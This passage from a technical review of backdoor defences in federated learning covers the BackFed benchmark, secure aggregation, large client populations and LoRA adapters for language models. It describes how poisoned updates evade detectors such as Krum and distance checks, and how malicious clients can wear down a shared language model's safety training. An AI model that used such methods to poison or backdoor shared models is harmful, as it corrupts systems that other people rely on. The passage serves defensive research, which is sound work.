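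IBA reached 100% against every defence in the table, but failures of detection don't fully explain this. *BackFed* describes detection as close to random against the optimised triggers, yet in its own figures Multi-Krum still caught 81.8% of the poisoned models under IBA, about as many as before. The trigger itself seems to account for much of the attack's success, because it already fooled the global model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned any model. A detector that compares models cannot remove a weakness that the benign models share. Making the global model less sensitive to such patterns would be more promising.

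The benchmark also trained models without any attackers to measure how much the defences reduce accuracy. Plain averaging reached a main-task accuracy of 74.8%, Krum 68.2% and FoolsGold only 10.2%. FoolsGold had also ended at 10% in CrowdGuard's comparison, so results from two separate implementations suggest the same weakness.

*BackFed* reports errors in the published code of several attacks, which made some earlier results wrong. The code for A3FL allowed poisoned images to contain values that no real image could have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. The code for 3DFed miscalculated a distance used by the detector that the attack was meant to evade, which made the detector look worse than it was. A later version of *BackFed*, for the 2026 ICLR conference, adds that most backdoor attacks need so much training time that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline.

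*BackFed* warns that its versions of the attacks and defences may contain errors. It tests no medical data, although hospitals are a standard example of who might use federated learning. It also tests no defence against an attacker who has adapted to that defence, so the good results for Krum are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Secure aggregation

*BackFed* assumes that the server can read every update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

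A common method uses random masks that cancel out. In the earlier example, the benign update was (0.3, 0.4) and the poisoned update was (0.4, −0.3). Suppose the two clients agree on a secret mask of (5, −2). One adds it to its update and sends (5.3, −1.6), and the other subtracts it and sends (−4.6, 1.7). The server adds the two messages and gets (0.7, 0.1), the correct total, but any distance it computes between them reflects the mask instead of the updates. With more clients, each pair can share its own mask.

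This rules out Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME, FLTrust, MESAS, Multi-Metrics, FedSurrogate and FedMAST in their ordinary form, because they need each client's update separately. BaFFLe and FedGT avoid the problem because they examine only combined updates.

A server could instead compute the distances under encryption. Rieger and colleagues object that such protocols put a heavy load on both clients and server. The load is heaviest for detectors that compare every pair of clients, which means 190 comparisons for 20 clients and 4,950 for 100, each over millions of numbers. MESAS compares each model only with the global one, but it also needs medians, minima and maxima. Finding these requires repeatedly checking which of two numbers is larger, which is slow under encryption. Some schemes save work by revealing the distances to the server while hiding the updates. Krum needs only the distances, but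 revealing them leaks some of the information that secure aggregation is meant to protect.

Protected hardware is the more practical choice for most of these detectors. Unlike CrowdGuard, a detector that uses only model parameters needs just one enclave, on the server. Rieger and colleagues cite an existing version of Krum that runs this way, and the design of MESAS seems to allow the same. With a ResNet-18 and twenty clients, the enclave would have to hold about 0.9 gigabytes of models. FedSurrogate and FedMAST would also have to store their client histories securely between rounds.

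### Larger populations

Most of the experiments have between 10 and 100 clients. That is realistic for a group of hospitals, but federated learning on phones can involve far more, and a detector that relies on each client's history then receives updates from that client very rarely.

*BackFed* includes a dataset of Reddit comments with 83,293 users, of whom the server draws 100 per round, so each user takes part about once every 830 rounds on average. FedMAST needs a user to appear five times to compute its drift score, which would take more than 4,000 rounds. For the benchmark's tweet dataset, with 660,120 users and 50 drawn per round, it would take about 66,000. Because users return so rarely, FoolsGold's running totals and FedSurrogate's average scores would also have almost no data, and the server has to judge most clients on a single update.

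One advantage of a large population is that an attacker needs many more accounts to control a given share of the clients. If the server draws 100 clients at random, the share of attackers among them will rarely be much larger than in the whole population. But where accounts are free, as on many phone apps, needing more of them may not be much of an obstacle.

### Language models and adapters

Little of the evidence for these detectors comes from language models. MESAS was tested on DistilBERT, and Multi-Metrics on tweets, but both tests involved sorting short texts into categories. *BackFed* deliberately uses models with fewer than 20 million parameters, while current language models have billions.

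Clients who fine-tune a large language model together usually do not send the whole model. A common technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the original weights *W*₀ of a layer and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, which together form an adapter. The layer then uses

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so the client sends only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

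The server then has to decide whether to compare the small matrices or their product. In the simplest adapter, *A* and *B* are single numbers. If one client submits *B* = 1 and *A* = 1, and another submits *B* = −1 and *A* = −1, both add 1 to the original weight. The two models are identical, but the cosine distance between the submitted pairs is 2, the maximum. Averaging *A* and *B* separately would give zero for both and erase what the clients had learned. Clients who start each round from the same adapter are unlikely to differ this much, but comparing the products is still safer because the product determines what the model does.

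Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether ordinary distance checks protect federated fine-tuning. Their server rejects an update if its Euclidean distance from the combined update is too large or its cosine similarity to the other updates is too high. The malicious clients could see the combined update and some of the benign clients' updates. The experiments used the language models DistilBERT, Pythia and Qwen2.5 to sort news articles and questions by topic. The attack reduced the shared model's accuracy by up to 26%, while the malicious updates stayed within the normal range on both measures.

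The attack aimed to damage the model and did not install a backdoor, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoor detection. But if updates that look normal can do this much visible damage, they could probably also carry a backdoor, which has to change ordinary behaviour far less. The result is evidence against simple distance checks on adapters. Cai and colleagues did not test MESAS, CrowdGuard or FedMAST, which examine much more than two distances.

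*BackFed* did install backdoors in two small language models. One predicted the next word in Reddit comments, and the other classified tweets as positive or negative. The attackers used a fixed sentence as the trigger, and backdoor accuracy stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended. However, the server used plain averaging and the attackers enlarged their updates, so a limit on the length of updates might have weakened the attack considerably, as it did with images.

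Adapters could reduce the amount of data some detectors need to send. With LoRA, the clients already have the frozen weights, so CrowdGuard's server would only need to send each client the other clients' adapters. For a model with 32 layers and two adapted matrices of the above size per layer, an adapter takes up about 17 megabytes, less than half as much as a ResNet-18. Running the models would be much harder, because a language model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and each client would have to run it inside an enclave once for every adapter under inspection.

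It is less clear whether adapters make backdoors easier to find. An attacker has fewer parameters to hide a backdoor in, but 65,536 numbers per matrix still leave far more freedom than six measures can capture. Attacks on a language model that writes text may also have a different goal. Cai and colleagues describe earlier work in which malicious clients trained on harmful requests and answers, which gradually weakened the shared model's safety training. Such an attack needs no trigger, so backdoor accuracy would not measure its success.
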